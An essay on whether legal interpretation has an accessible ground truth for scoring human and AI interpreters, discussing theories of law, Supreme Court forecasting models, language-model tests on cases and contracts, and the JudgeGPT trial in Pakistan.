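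Greenberg (2017), in *What Makes a Method of Legal Interpretation Correct?*, argues that a method is correct if it accurately identifies the law, so we cannot identify the correct method without knowing what makes the law what it is. Greenberg compares legal facts to facts about trade. The American trade deficit for 2016 depends on imports and exports, so we find it by totaling each and subtracting. Likewise, a chess position is checkmate if the king is in check and no move gets it out, so we look for those two things. If certain facts together determine the content of the law, an interpreter has to find those facts and then work out from them what the law is.

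Economists agree that they should subtract exports from imports, even if imports are hard to count, whereas lawyers disagree about f itself. Greenberg supposes, for illustration, that a statute changes the law in the way the legislature intended if that intention is clear, and otherwise according to its literal meaning. Under that rule, if the minutes show that the council clearly meant to ban only private traffic, the ambulance was lawfully in the park. But if only the literal meaning counts, the minutes are irrelevant and the ambulance was there unlawfully. Two interpreters could therefore apply their methods correctly and still give opposite answers.

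Theories of law differ over what makes a method of interpretation correct. On Hart's theory, as Greenberg explains it, the shared practice of judges does. Textualism would be correct if a large majority of judges regularly followed it, were disposed to criticise colleagues who didn't, and considered such criticism justified. American judges have no such shared practice. They agree only on platitudes, such as that the legislature's intention is important, so on Hart's theory it is indeterminate which of the rival methods is correct. On Dworkin's theory, the method used by Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge, is correct however few real judges use it. On Greenberg's own theory, the law depends roughly on the moral consequences of what legislatures and other legal institutions do.

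Greenberg was responding to William Baude and Stephen Sachs, who had hoped to bypass these theories by using the law's own rules of interpretation. One such rule, enacted by many legislatures, is that singular words in a statute include the plural. But a provision like this is also a legal text, and to find out what it requires we again need to know how texts make law.

Graham, in *The Standard Picture and Statutory Interpretation*, defends a simpler theory, in which what a law says directly explains what legal change it makes. This might remove some of the difficulty, but an answer key based on it would still have to specify what kind of meaning counts, because the literal meaning of a sentence can differ from what its author was trying to communicate. Greenberg complains in *Legal Interpretation and Natural Law* that it is "utterly unclear" what method textualists want interpreters to use.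 The right method may also vary by place. *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* treats the duties of interpreters as binding social conventions, which can differ from one legal system to another, so an answer key that is correct in Ohio might be wrong in France.

Someone who picks a textualist answer key has therefore taken a side before the test begins. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgments removed from one stage of interpretation reappear at another. Their example is the use of AI to decide constitutional cases, where someone must still choose how to frame the question. Similarly, whoever writes an answer key makes the contested choices for everyone scored against it.

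Greenberg adds in a footnote that a good method may have to allow for its users' limitations, so the argument from formulas could still apply. Perhaps purpose is part of f, but judges are so bad at identifying purposes that they would find the law more often by sticking to the words. As with Burgess's crude equal weights, though, we would need a record of the right answers to know whether this works.

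### Would ground truth make interpretation unnecessary?

Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that experiments can show how closely a language model's interpretations match other measurements of meaning, such as dictionaries, surveys and judges' opinions, but not whether the interpretations are correct. They add that if legal meaning had an accessible ground truth, interpretation would be unnecessary.

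That aside is mistaken, because interpretation would be unnecessary only if people could look up the answer cheaply before they had to act. People want a forecast this morning even though they will know by tomorrow evening whether it rained. Doctors judge sore throats by looking at them, even though a laboratory could test a swab, because the test takes time and money. A criterion for checking interpretations can arrive even later. If a council sealed the answers to 100 questions about its ordinance in an envelope and opened it five years later, officials would have to interpret the ordinance in the meantime, and we could score their interpretations afterwards. A textualist might object that the envelope contained only the council's opinions. Some researchers have tried a similar test on contracts by masking a term and asking an interpreter to infer it from the rest.

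The better reason to believe that legal questions have no accessible ground truth is that no later event shows whether an interpretation was correct. The need to interpret laws does not establish this. Whether it rains doesn't depend on the forecast, but fines under the vehicle ban result from how it was interpreted, appeals produce further interpretations, and amendments make new law.

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm checkmate by going through the possible moves, without needing a later event. Some legal questions can be checked in a similar way. Given a person's income and the threshold for a tax credit, anyone can check whether the income is too high. Hard cases in law have neither a later event to check the answer against nor a procedure of this kind that competent people accept.

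Taken literally, the claim that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth is too broad. Grimmelmann and colleagues themselves recommend testing AI on routine tasks, such as finding choice-of-venue clauses in contracts, and say that the many precedents for ordinary cases can serve as benchmarks. The claim is much stronger if limited to hard cases.

In 2020, Kevin Tobia surveyed 2,800 English speakers about the meaning of statutory terms. Judges who used neither dictionaries nor corpus linguistics (searching large collections of text for patterns of usage) came closer to the public's answers than those tools did. When a corpus search conflicts with other evidence of meaning, Tobia sees three possibilities: the search may be closer to the word's shared meaning, it may be further from it, or there may be no shared meaning to find. Nobody has found an independent standard for the meaning of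 disputed words that would show which of these is true.

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who favour using language models to interpret contracts, concede that we can't really know what the parties intended. They treat an interpretation as accurate if it gets as close as possible to what the parties would have said. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that this standard becomes circular if the model's guess is also supposed to be the closest we can get.

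### Easy cases

Competent lawyers agree on most legal questions. Hart argues that general words would be useless for communication without familiar cases that practically nobody disputes. Even vague standards have such cases. The law may require a "fair rate" without saying what that is, but an extortionate rate is plainly unfair. Some exceptions are clear too, such as the self-defence exception to the rule against killing.

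Researchers can check interpretations against widely agreed answers, although these answers are themselves people's judgments, not an independent criterion. How far to trust the agreement depends partly on the theory of law. For Hart, the standards that judges apply exist because judges accept them, so judges could hardly be wrong about all the clear cases at once. For Dworkin, a consensus could be mistaken, though it would still be good evidence. On either view, an interpreter who reads a ban on vehicles in the park as allowing delivery vans has failed the test. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a method that always favours the party with the longer name. It is perfectly predictable, but a few easy cases are enough to rule it out.

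Easy cases are much less useful for choosing among serious methods, because textualists, intentionalists and purposivists agree on them. All three would exclude the delivery van, for example. Greenberg suggests that a theorist could start with firm convictions about how particular cases should come out, then adjust the theory and the convictions until they fit together. But the methods give different results in cases like the ambulance, where people's convictions are also more likely to differ.

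These disputed cases are more likely to reach court. A van driver who sees that the ban plainly applies will usually pay the fine, and an official usually won't issue one if the ban plainly doesn't apply. The parties have more reason to go to court if each thinks it could win. Suppose that 10,000 questions arise under the ordinance and lawyers would agree about 9,900 of them. If 10 of these easy questions and 20 of the 100 hard ones reach court, hard questions make up 1% of all the questions but two thirds of those before the court.

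Two interpreters could both answer all 9,900 easy questions correctly, giving them perfect scores on every question that has an answer key, and still disagree about all 100 of the others. As in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, any difference in their accuracy must come from the questions on which they disagree. If one competent interpreter sticks to the ban's words and another makes exceptions, they will disagree mostly about cases where lawyers don't agree on an answer.

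## Court decisions as the answer key

Lawyers disagree about hard cases, but a court that hears one has to decide it, so an obvious proposal is to use court decisions as the answer key. A tester gives an interpreter the papers in a case, asks how the case should come out, and checks the answer against the court's decision. Courts decide many cases, each decision has a date and a recorded result, and the interpreter usually has no influence over it. Court decisions resemble Burgess's parole records more closely than any other answer key for law does.

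### Law as prediction

If the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. was right, court decisions are a true criterion for statements about the law. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Holmes looked at law as a "bad man" would. This man cares nothing for ethics or legal theory but wants to avoid jail and damages, so he only wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes largely agreed, and wrote that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

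On this theory, a lawyer who tells the ambulance driver that the vehicle ban applies is forecasting that a court would uphold the fine. A researcher could collect 100 such forecasts, wait for the rulings and calculate their Brier loss, as for the parolees.

For some purposes, accuracy in predicting court decisions is the right thing to measure. A driver deciding whether to contest a fine needs a forecast, and so does a company deciding whether to settle. There is no obvious reason why Meehl's findings about other experts would not apply to lawyers who make such forecasts.

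### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) is the closest legal parallel to Meehl's comparisons. For every case argued in the US Supreme Court's term that began in October 2002, a statistical model and a group of legal experts predicted before oral argument whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

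The model used six facts about each case, which Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) list in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, a shorter account by the same team:

- the regional appeals court the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the decision below
- the type of respondent, the party defending it
- whether the decision below was liberal or conservative
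- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The team built classification trees, which are flow charts that sort cases by one fact after another, from the 628 cases the same nine justices had already decided. Two trees predicted which cases the Court would decide unanimously. If those two didn't give a clear prediction, nine more trees predicted the vote of each justice.

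The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor shows how crude this was. When the model did not predict a unanimous decision, it predicted she would vote to reverse any liberal decision. That year the Court heard two challenges to the use of race in university admissions, one about a law school and one about undergraduates. The six facts were the same in both, so the model predicted a vote to reverse in both. She voted to reverse in the undergraduate case and to affirm in the law school case.

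The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each predicted only cases in their own field, without talking to the others assigned to the case. They could use any information they liked.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes predicted correctly | 75.0% (51 of 68) | 59.1% (101 of 171) |
| Justices' votes predicted correctly | 66.7% (400 of 600) | 67.9% (1,015 of 1,494) |

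The experts predicted votes slightly better but outcomes much worse, because they were bad at predicting O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. They were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices.

One term is a small sample, and the model's lead shrinks if the experts on each case are treated as a panel that decides by majority. The panel was right in 40 of the 61 cases that had a majority, or 66%. The model's lead over the panel is small enough to be chance after allowing for the other seven cases, which had no majority. Because of a bug, the forecasts first posted on the project's website were also not the model's real ones, and the team had to replace them.

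Both scores look less impressive next to the simple rule of always predicting reversal. Legalytics, a newsletter that analyses the Court statistically, puts petitioners' historical success rate at 66% or more. The rule should therefore be right in about two thirds of cases in a typical term, more often than the individual experts were.

The experts did significantly better than the model in one area, a group of eight cases about judicial power, most of which raised narrow questions of procedure. One was about whether the wording of a statute stopped an employer from moving a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues suggest that such cases depended on statutory text and precedent, which the experts could read and the model could not.

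Formulas can match or beat legal experts when there is a recorded outcome to predict. But Martin and colleagues call their model "essentially nonlegal", because none of the six facts it uses concerns what a statute or precedent requires. If court rulings were the answer key for legal interpretation, this model would count as the best interpreter of that term's cases, even though it did no interpretation.

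### Later forecasts, including language models

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) later used a much larger model, which combined many classification trees to predict more than 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 votes. The model correctly predicted about 70% of the outcomes and 72% of the votes.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a neural network on fifteen years of the Court's decisions, filings and oral arguments, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The network correctly predicted 82% of the cases and 74% of the votes. The combined forecasts of players in FantasySCOTUS, a public forecasting contest, were right for 76% of that term's cases and 80% of the votes. A term later, the players' combined forecasts were right in almost 95% of cases, according to Nielson's *An Unsurprising Term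 from an Unsurprising Court*. The players are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Some terms are easier to predict than others, so it makes little sense to compare two forecasters' scores from different terms.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up, not from analysis of the case.

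A forecaster can get a respectable score while misjudging what kind of case the Court is deciding. For example, a forecaster who knows only that the Court has six conservatives and three liberals might always predict a 6–3 split. If the Court unanimously decides for the side that the forecaster expected the conservatives to favour, the forecaster gets the winner and six of the nine votes right. Counting votes also makes the test look larger than it is. Legalytics counts 495 votes in the term's signed decisions, but these come from only 56 decisions, and justices who usually vote together add little independent evidence.

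The four models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow and often technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a similar result from a test on the previous term's briefs. The AI model predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous and 42% would split 6–3, but the actual figures were 42% and 15%. A model that predicted a political split in a case decided on technical grounds had missed the legal point that decided the case, even if it named the right winner.

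A high score can also come from politics alone. Stiglitz's network correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions. Stiglitz thinks this is because those cases divide the justices along ideological and other familiar lines. The network also did well on judicial power cases, where the law may explain the pattern. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't show whether politics or law made the decisions predictable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor took the success of AI systems at predicting the Court as a criticism of her colleagues and herself. "It shows we're way too predictable," she said, according to the Washington Examiner article *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*.

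### Forecasting a ruling and deciding a case

Holmes's theory helps the driver and the driver's lawyer, but not the judge. If the judge hearing the ambulance case asks what the court will do, she is asking what she herself will do. Whether she predicts that she will uphold the fine or cancel it, she can make the prediction correct by deciding that way. The accuracy of her prediction therefore gives her no reason to prefer either decision.

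A trial judge could try to forecast how the appeal court would rule, but the highest court has no court above it to forecast, so its judges need some other basis for their decisions. An AI system whose rulings were final would be in the same position. If court decisions were the answer key, its rulings would always count as correct because they would be part of the key.

Lawyers and AI systems that don't decide cases can avoid this circularity, since the court's ruling is separate from their answer. But a final ruling can be mistaken, as Hart's comparison with a scorer showed, and an answer key made of rulings includes every judicial error as a correct answer. Suppose 1,000 legal questions each have two possible answers, and the courts get 900 of them right.

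| Interpreter | Correct answers | Agreement with the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 90% |
| Copies the courts, mistakes included | 900 | 100% |
| Right on 950, with errors unrelated to the courts' | 950 | 86% |
| Right on 800, with errors unrelated to the courts' | 800 | 74% |

The last two rows are fairly reassuring. If the interpreter is right with probability a, the courts are right with probability c, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree with probability ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). As long as the courts are right more than half the time, a better interpreter will agree with them more often, so the agreement rate ranks interpreters correctly, even though it understates their accuracy.

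The second row is the problem, because an interpreter that has learned the courts' mistakes scores higher than one that makes none. Systematic errors in arrest records distort the results of formulas in the same way. Using rulings as rewards to train an AI system would create the same problem.

The forecasting studies suggest that the Court's decisions have systematic patterns that a statistical model can learn without any legal texts. Not all of these patterns are errors. Martin and colleagues' tree predicted that O'Connor would tend to uphold conservative decisions from one regional appeals court, probably, they think, because of how the Court chooses its cases. Some patterns may reflect real differences in how well the lower courts apply the law. A list of rulings can't show which patterns are mistakes.

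Rulings also make a coarse answer key. The Forecasting Project counted a decision as a reversal even if the Court reversed only part of it. An interpreter who said the ambulance driver should win because ambulances aren't vehicles would match a court that let the driver off because of a law on emergency crews. Yet the two readings would lead to opposite results for a private car rushing someone to hospital. Martin and colleagues note that lawyers care at least as much about the form the law takes as about who wins. A statistical model could in principle predict the Court's legal reasons, but someone would first have to devise a reliable way to code legal arguments across many types of case.

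### Unikowsky's test of Claude

In June 2024 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky used court decisions to test an AI system as a judge. He gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, the briefs in every case the Supreme Court had decided after full argument so far that term, and asked it to decide the cases. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his account at length.

Claude decided 27 of the 37 cases (73%) the same way the Court did. Unikowsky thought Claude's result was reasonable in all of the other ten, and he often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude was already "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice".

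The 73% is weak evidence by itself. With only 37 cases, the margin of error runs from about 57% to 85%. If petitioners won at their usual rate, someone who favoured the petitioner every time would have matched the Court in 24 or 25 of the cases.

Grimmelmann and colleagues have a more basic objection about the ten disagreements. If the Court is the answer key, Claude got ten cases wrong, and an error rate of 27% is too high for a judge. If Claude had the better argument in some of the ten, Unikowsky's own judgment replaces the Court as the answer key for those cases, and anyone who accepts the result has to trust his judgment over the Court's. He may deserve that trust. Grimmelmann and colleagues say they often find his arguments more convincing than those of the judges he criticises. But the number of times Claude agreed with the Court can't show that Claude is better than the Court. To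 show that, Unikowsky would have to state his own standard of good judging and give evidence that Claude meets it.

If the Court was wrong in several of the ten cases where Claude disagreed with it, it was probably also wrong in some of the 27 where Claude agreed, and Claude made the same mistake in those. Unikowsky therefore cannot treat the 73% as a minimum and add the disagreements he thinks Claude won. He would have to mark all 37 cases again by his own standard.

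He had a better reason for discounting at least one of the ten. In *DeVillier v. Texas*, the Court sent the case back without deciding the question the parties had raised, so Claude had no ruling on that question to match. The Forecasting Project also left out eight of the term's 76 argued cases, including three that the Court dismissed without an opinion. Such exclusions are fair if the tester applies them to every case, including those where the model and the Court agreed. A tester who looks for reasons to exclude cases only after a disagreement will find some and raise the score.

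### Reversal on appeal

Unikowsky later proposed using AI to decide American veterans' benefits claims and letting anyone who doubts the result appeal to a human judge. Appeals might also help measure accuracy. If a higher court reverses one interpreter's decisions more often than another's, the first may be making more mistakes.

Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, defend a version of this idea. They accept that most areas of law lack a criterion, so they define an error as a decision most judges would consider wrong. They give four reasons to expect appeals to correct such errors. Appeal judges usually sit in panels and can argue with each other. A majority of several judges tends to be more accurate than one judge, even if they don't talk. Higher courts hear fewer cases and can spend more time and money on each. Losing parties are more likely to appeal decisions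 that are wrong.

The second reason rests on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they vote independently, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three will be right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. Adding judges helps only if they are right more often than not. They surely are in easy cases, but nobody knows whether they are in hard ones. Judges with similar training may also make the same mistakes, in which case their votes are not independent.

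The fourth reason applies even if appeal judges are no more accurate than trial judges. Laqueur and Copus point out that if only wrong decisions reached the appeal court, its judges could correct half of them by flipping coins. Appeals can therefore still improve a court system.

Reversal is good evidence of a mistake when the appeal court can point to an error that practically every lawyer would recognize, such as a statute the trial judge overlooked. In a hard case, it may show only which court decided last. Suppose two equally able panels hear the same 100 hard cases and disagree about 30. Whichever panel sits second will reverse the other in those 30 cases, so the order in which they sit determines whose decisions count as errors.

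The higher court has also usually read the decision it is reviewing, whereas an arresting officer rarely sees the psychiatrist's forecast. An appeal judge may be influenced by the trial judge's reasons, or may leave a doubtful ruling alone out of deference.

Laqueur and Copus propose a modest use for their definition of error. They would train an algorithm on a court's past decisions to estimate how many of its judges would disagree with a new decision, then send the most unusual decisions to human reviewers. This is a sensible way to find careless work, but it would also flag a judge who was right when most colleagues were wrong. Laqueur and Copus more or less concede this when they say they aim to help a court advance its own conception of justice.

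### Which cases reach a higher court

Most decisions never go to appeal. The loser may accept the result, be unable to afford the fee, or decide that a small fine isn't worth the paperwork and delay. Some courts also use staff to screen out some appeals. The decisions that remain are a poor sample of an interpreter's work.

Suppose two officials each make 1,000 rulings under the park ordinance, and the appeal court never makes a mistake. People fined by the first official appeal readily, while those fined by the second rarely appeal unless they have a strong case.

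| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken rulings | 100 | 50 |
| Appeals | 40 | 25 |
| Rulings reversed | 20 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 80% |

The second official makes half as many mistakes, but has the same number of reversals and loses a much larger share of the appeals people bring. Ranking the officials by appeals per 1,000 rulings gives the right order here, but only because of how I chose the appellants' habits. If the second official's drivers had been more willing to appeal than the first's, that ranking could have been wrong too.

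As with the park ordinance, the cases that reach court are harder than most. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties settle the lopsided disputes, so the cases that go to judgment tend to be close to even. Researchers usually test this by looking at how often plaintiffs win. But a 50% success rate could come from cases that were all uncertain, or from equal numbers of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz used the neural network's forecasts to distinguish these possibilities. The forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. For the test term, most of its estimated chances of reversal were a little above 50%, and there were few certain losers. This largely supports Priest and Klein, allowing for the Court's power to choose its cases.

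Supreme Court cases therefore test an interpreter mostly on uncertain questions. An interpreter that scored 75% on them could be nearly perfect on the questions people ask lawyers every day, or could often get them wrong. The Court also reverses in most of its cases, which doesn't mean that lower courts are usually wrong, because it selects a small number of cases from a very large supply.

Widespread forecasting could make the sample of decided cases worse. Stiglitz warns that if parties settle based on predictions, courts will see fewer of the cases that seem hopeless under existing law but might persuade a judge to change it. The rulings in the answer key would then grow older, and courts would have fewer chances to correct the mistaken ones.

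### Appeals in the JudgeGPT trial

The largest experiment to use appeals in this way took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges that they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 got JudgeGPT and training in using it, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

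Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts in which more or fewer judges had received the tool and its training in March 2024. A district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year than it otherwise would have, an increase of 6.3%. The same 20-point increase in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a drop of less than 1% from the average rate. If the judges had been deciding faster but worse, losing parties might have appealed more often.

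Mehmood and colleagues treat the fall as only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant under their stricter corrections. But appeals did not surge, which is some evidence against a large increase in decisions that the losing side thought worth challenging.

It is much weaker evidence about whether the judges read the law correctly. The appeals went to other judges of the same trial courts. The records show how many people appealed but not how many were right to, because reversals by the higher courts may take several years to appear. A clearer judgment might persuade the losing party to give up even if the judge misread the statute. Problems could also be missed because the records cover only about nine months after the training. A court that speeds up resolves more cases immediately, but some of the resulting appeals arrive the following year.

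The trial also tested judges using an assistant, not an AI system interpreting law on its own. Judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. They used about a fifth to delegate work closer to judging, such as working out the right decision or supplying the reasoning for it. The district figures don't show whether the cases in which judges delegated such work led to more appeals than the rest.

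Because reversals were years away, Mehmood and colleagues looked for an earlier sign of quality. They had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training, without being told which was which. The model chose the later opinion as the better one in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted training, against 42% for the control group. To check these choices, the researchers asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to compare some of the same pairs. The lawyers' pooled choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time, and the two lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

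## Tests built so that the right answer is known

Researchers can write their own questions and fix the answers in advance instead of relying on court rulings. They might hide a clause of a real contract and ask readers what it provided, or tell judges what the law is and see whether they apply it. They can also ask the public what a word means, or translate a statute into logic and use a computer to work out the result.

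### Hidden contract terms

Developers train some language models by hiding words in ordinary sentences and having the model guess them. The original word is the answer, so nobody has to label anything. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) turned this training method into a test of legal interpretation. They offer it as a reply to Grimmelmann and colleagues, who wrote that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth.

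Arbel and Hoffman took three signed contracts from American court files, hid one clause in each, and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle:

- **Artist.** A talent agency booked a concert for a rapper, who slipped, fell and had to cancel. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show never happened, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.
- **Contingency fee.** An injured worker hired a law firm and the next day accepted $60,000 from the employer without telling the firm. Under the hidden clause, a client who settled without the firm's consent still owed its full percentage.
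- **Bottles.** A tea company told its supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier bill for stock it held because of a purchase order or a forecast.

Readers saw the rest of the contract and the dispute, then chose among four answers.

| Readers | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25% |
| Lay readers | 465 people | 55% |
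| Lawyers and judges | 48 people | 59% |
| Six language models | 120 runs | 88% |

A group of 77 law students did slightly better than the lay readers. The lawyers' lead over both groups was too small to be statistically significant.

Accuracy varied widely between contracts. Lay readers were right 71% of the time about the law firm's fee but only 32% of the time about the agency's commission. Lawyers did much better than lay readers on both of these contracts but worse on the bottle contract. Most of the lawyers who got that one wrong answered that the tea company had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which Arbel and Hoffman think is the usual arrangement in the trade. By assuming an ordinary deal, these lawyers made the opposite mistake from Melton's counselors, who saw special cases where there were none. A single contract is weak evidence of which mistake lawyers make more often.

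The models also did worst on the bottles, answering correctly in 84 of 120 runs, about as often as lay readers and students. The follow-up question was what price the supplier could charge. The clause allowed the current market price, or the cost of materials plus storage. The models got this wrong in all 84 successful runs, and in 81 of them they chose the price listed in the contract's first section. Across all three contracts, the models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people and 6% for guessing.

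A reader who knows what such contracts usually say could do well without reading this one closely. To check for this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title, and accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Guessing gets 25%, so about two thirds of the models' gain over guessing came from general expectations about such deals, and a third from the text. The proportions varied by contract. Removing the text made no real difference for the law firm's fee or the bottles, but reduced accuracy on the agency's commission almost to chance.

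They also had a model help rewrite each contract to favour the other side, but kept the same questions and answer options. Accuracy fell to 60%. The models' answers shifted with the new text, but not enough.

Three contracts are a small sample, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the main test on 119 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator, mostly in 2026. The six models recovered 87% of the hidden clauses. They did best on standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on clauses about who covers whose losses (61%). Two of the models had published training cut-offs that came before the filing of 112 of the contracts. Both did as well on these as on the rest, so memorisation alone doesn't explain their results.

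All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed the usual arrangement. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner. Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort all 119 clauses by whether they followed the market or legal default. Accuracy was 93.6% on clauses that followed the default and 59.8% on those that didn't.

An overall score therefore depends on how many unusual clauses the test contains. Judging from these figures, about 22 of the 119 were unusual. If half had been, the models would have scored about 77%. Arbel and Hoffman point out that even 60% is higher than the score of any group of people they tested, but the lawyers scored their 59% on different questions. No people took the 119-contract test, so nobody knows how lawyers would do on its unusual clauses.

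Another check used yes-or-no questions about who should win. In a trial set of 60 contracts, the models were right 76% of the time when given only a neutral description of the dispute and 82% of the time when also given the contract, so most of the score came from the description. Among 145 later contracts, Arbel and Hoffman picked out the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the text. Supplying the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%, a clear improvement but still no better than chance.

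### From the hidden clause to the dispute

The hidden clause is a true criterion for one question, namely what the parties wrote. The parties signed it before any reader guessed at its wording, so the guesses could not affect it.

Arbel and Hoffman mostly asked who should win the dispute, though, and answering that requires interpreting the clause. In the bottles contract, the supplier could bill for stock held because of a forecast if, among other things, it had held the stock for more than three months. Two of the four options said that the tea company had to pay, one because the supplier had relied on the company's projection and the other because the bottles had sat unsold for a long time. Arbel and Hoffman marked only the first as correct, so a reader who recovered the clause word for word could still have been marked wrong. They admit that the second option is tempting and that the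 clause's grammar is awkward.

The parties' written terms may also differ from what the law requires of them. Under American rules of professional conduct, the client decides whether to settle, so a court might refuse to enforce the law firm's clause. A reader who predicted that refusal would be wrong according to this answer key.

The larger difficulty is that real disputes are often about terms nobody wrote. Parties may leave a term out because they couldn't agree on it, because it wasn't worth the cost of drafting, or because it never occurred to them. Arbel and Hoffman say their test comes closest to cases in which the parties agreed on a term but failed to write it down. It reveals little about cases in which the parties disagreed or didn't want a court to supply a term. Arbel and Hoffman guess that these cases make up most live contract disputes.

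They suggest that masking might even work for statutes. Suppose a researcher collects 100 park ordinances that expressly exempt ambulances, hides the exemptions, and asks whether an ambulance may enter. An interpreter who always says yes will score 100%. But the ordinance in the ambulance driver's town has no exemption. Its council may have thought one too obvious to mention, forgotten about ambulances, or decided to keep them out. The 100 ordinances are weak evidence of what that council intended, because they come from councils that thought of the problem and wrote down a solution.

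### Law stated in advance

An experimenter can also supply the law and check whether people apply it. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, did this with 61 US federal judges, who each had 50 minutes and a realistic file on a car accident. The accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. In the scenario, the judge sat in a third state, Wyoming or South Dakota, and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. The choice could determine whether a cap on damages applied.

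Wyoming has a rule for this, which is to use the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which is to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. The correct answers were therefore:

| Judge sits in | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
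|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which should have made no difference. This gave eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges on each.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-5. It followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, in 100% of its decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges had followed the law in 52% of their decisions, about the rate expected by chance. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

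In the Wyoming half of this test, anyone who knows where the accident happened can check the answer, as with the income threshold for a tax credit. All the judges got it right in two of the four Wyoming versions, but some chose the wrong state's law in the other two. Few lawyers would deny that those judges made mistakes. In a blog summary that Lutzi (2023) published under the paper's title, Klerman and Spamann write that the judges were less predictable than the two researchers had expected, even under seemingly clear rules.

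When the right answer is known, researchers can also see whether judges' mistakes tend to favour one side. The same summary reports some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft adds that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

The right answer is less certain in the South Dakota half. A judge applying the standard has to decide whether the place of the accident or the parties' shared home is the more significant connection between a state and the dispute. Klerman and Spamann may well have the better reading of South Dakota law, but their answer still depends on interpretation, and the judges tended to prefer the place of the accident.

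Suppose 30 judges heard the case in South Dakota, and 12 chose the law of the parties' home state while 18 chose that of the place of the accident. The scores would depend on the answer key as follows:

| Answer accepted for South Dakota | Judges' score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Home state only | 40% | 100% |
| Place of accident only | 60% | 0% |
| Either | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5's perfect record in South Dakota therefore shows that it consistently read the standard as the experimenters did. Posner and Saran acknowledge much of this. They kept the original definition of an error to keep the two studies comparable, but say a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The 52% combines both states, so an unknown part of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges depends on Klerman and Spamann's reading of South Dakota law.

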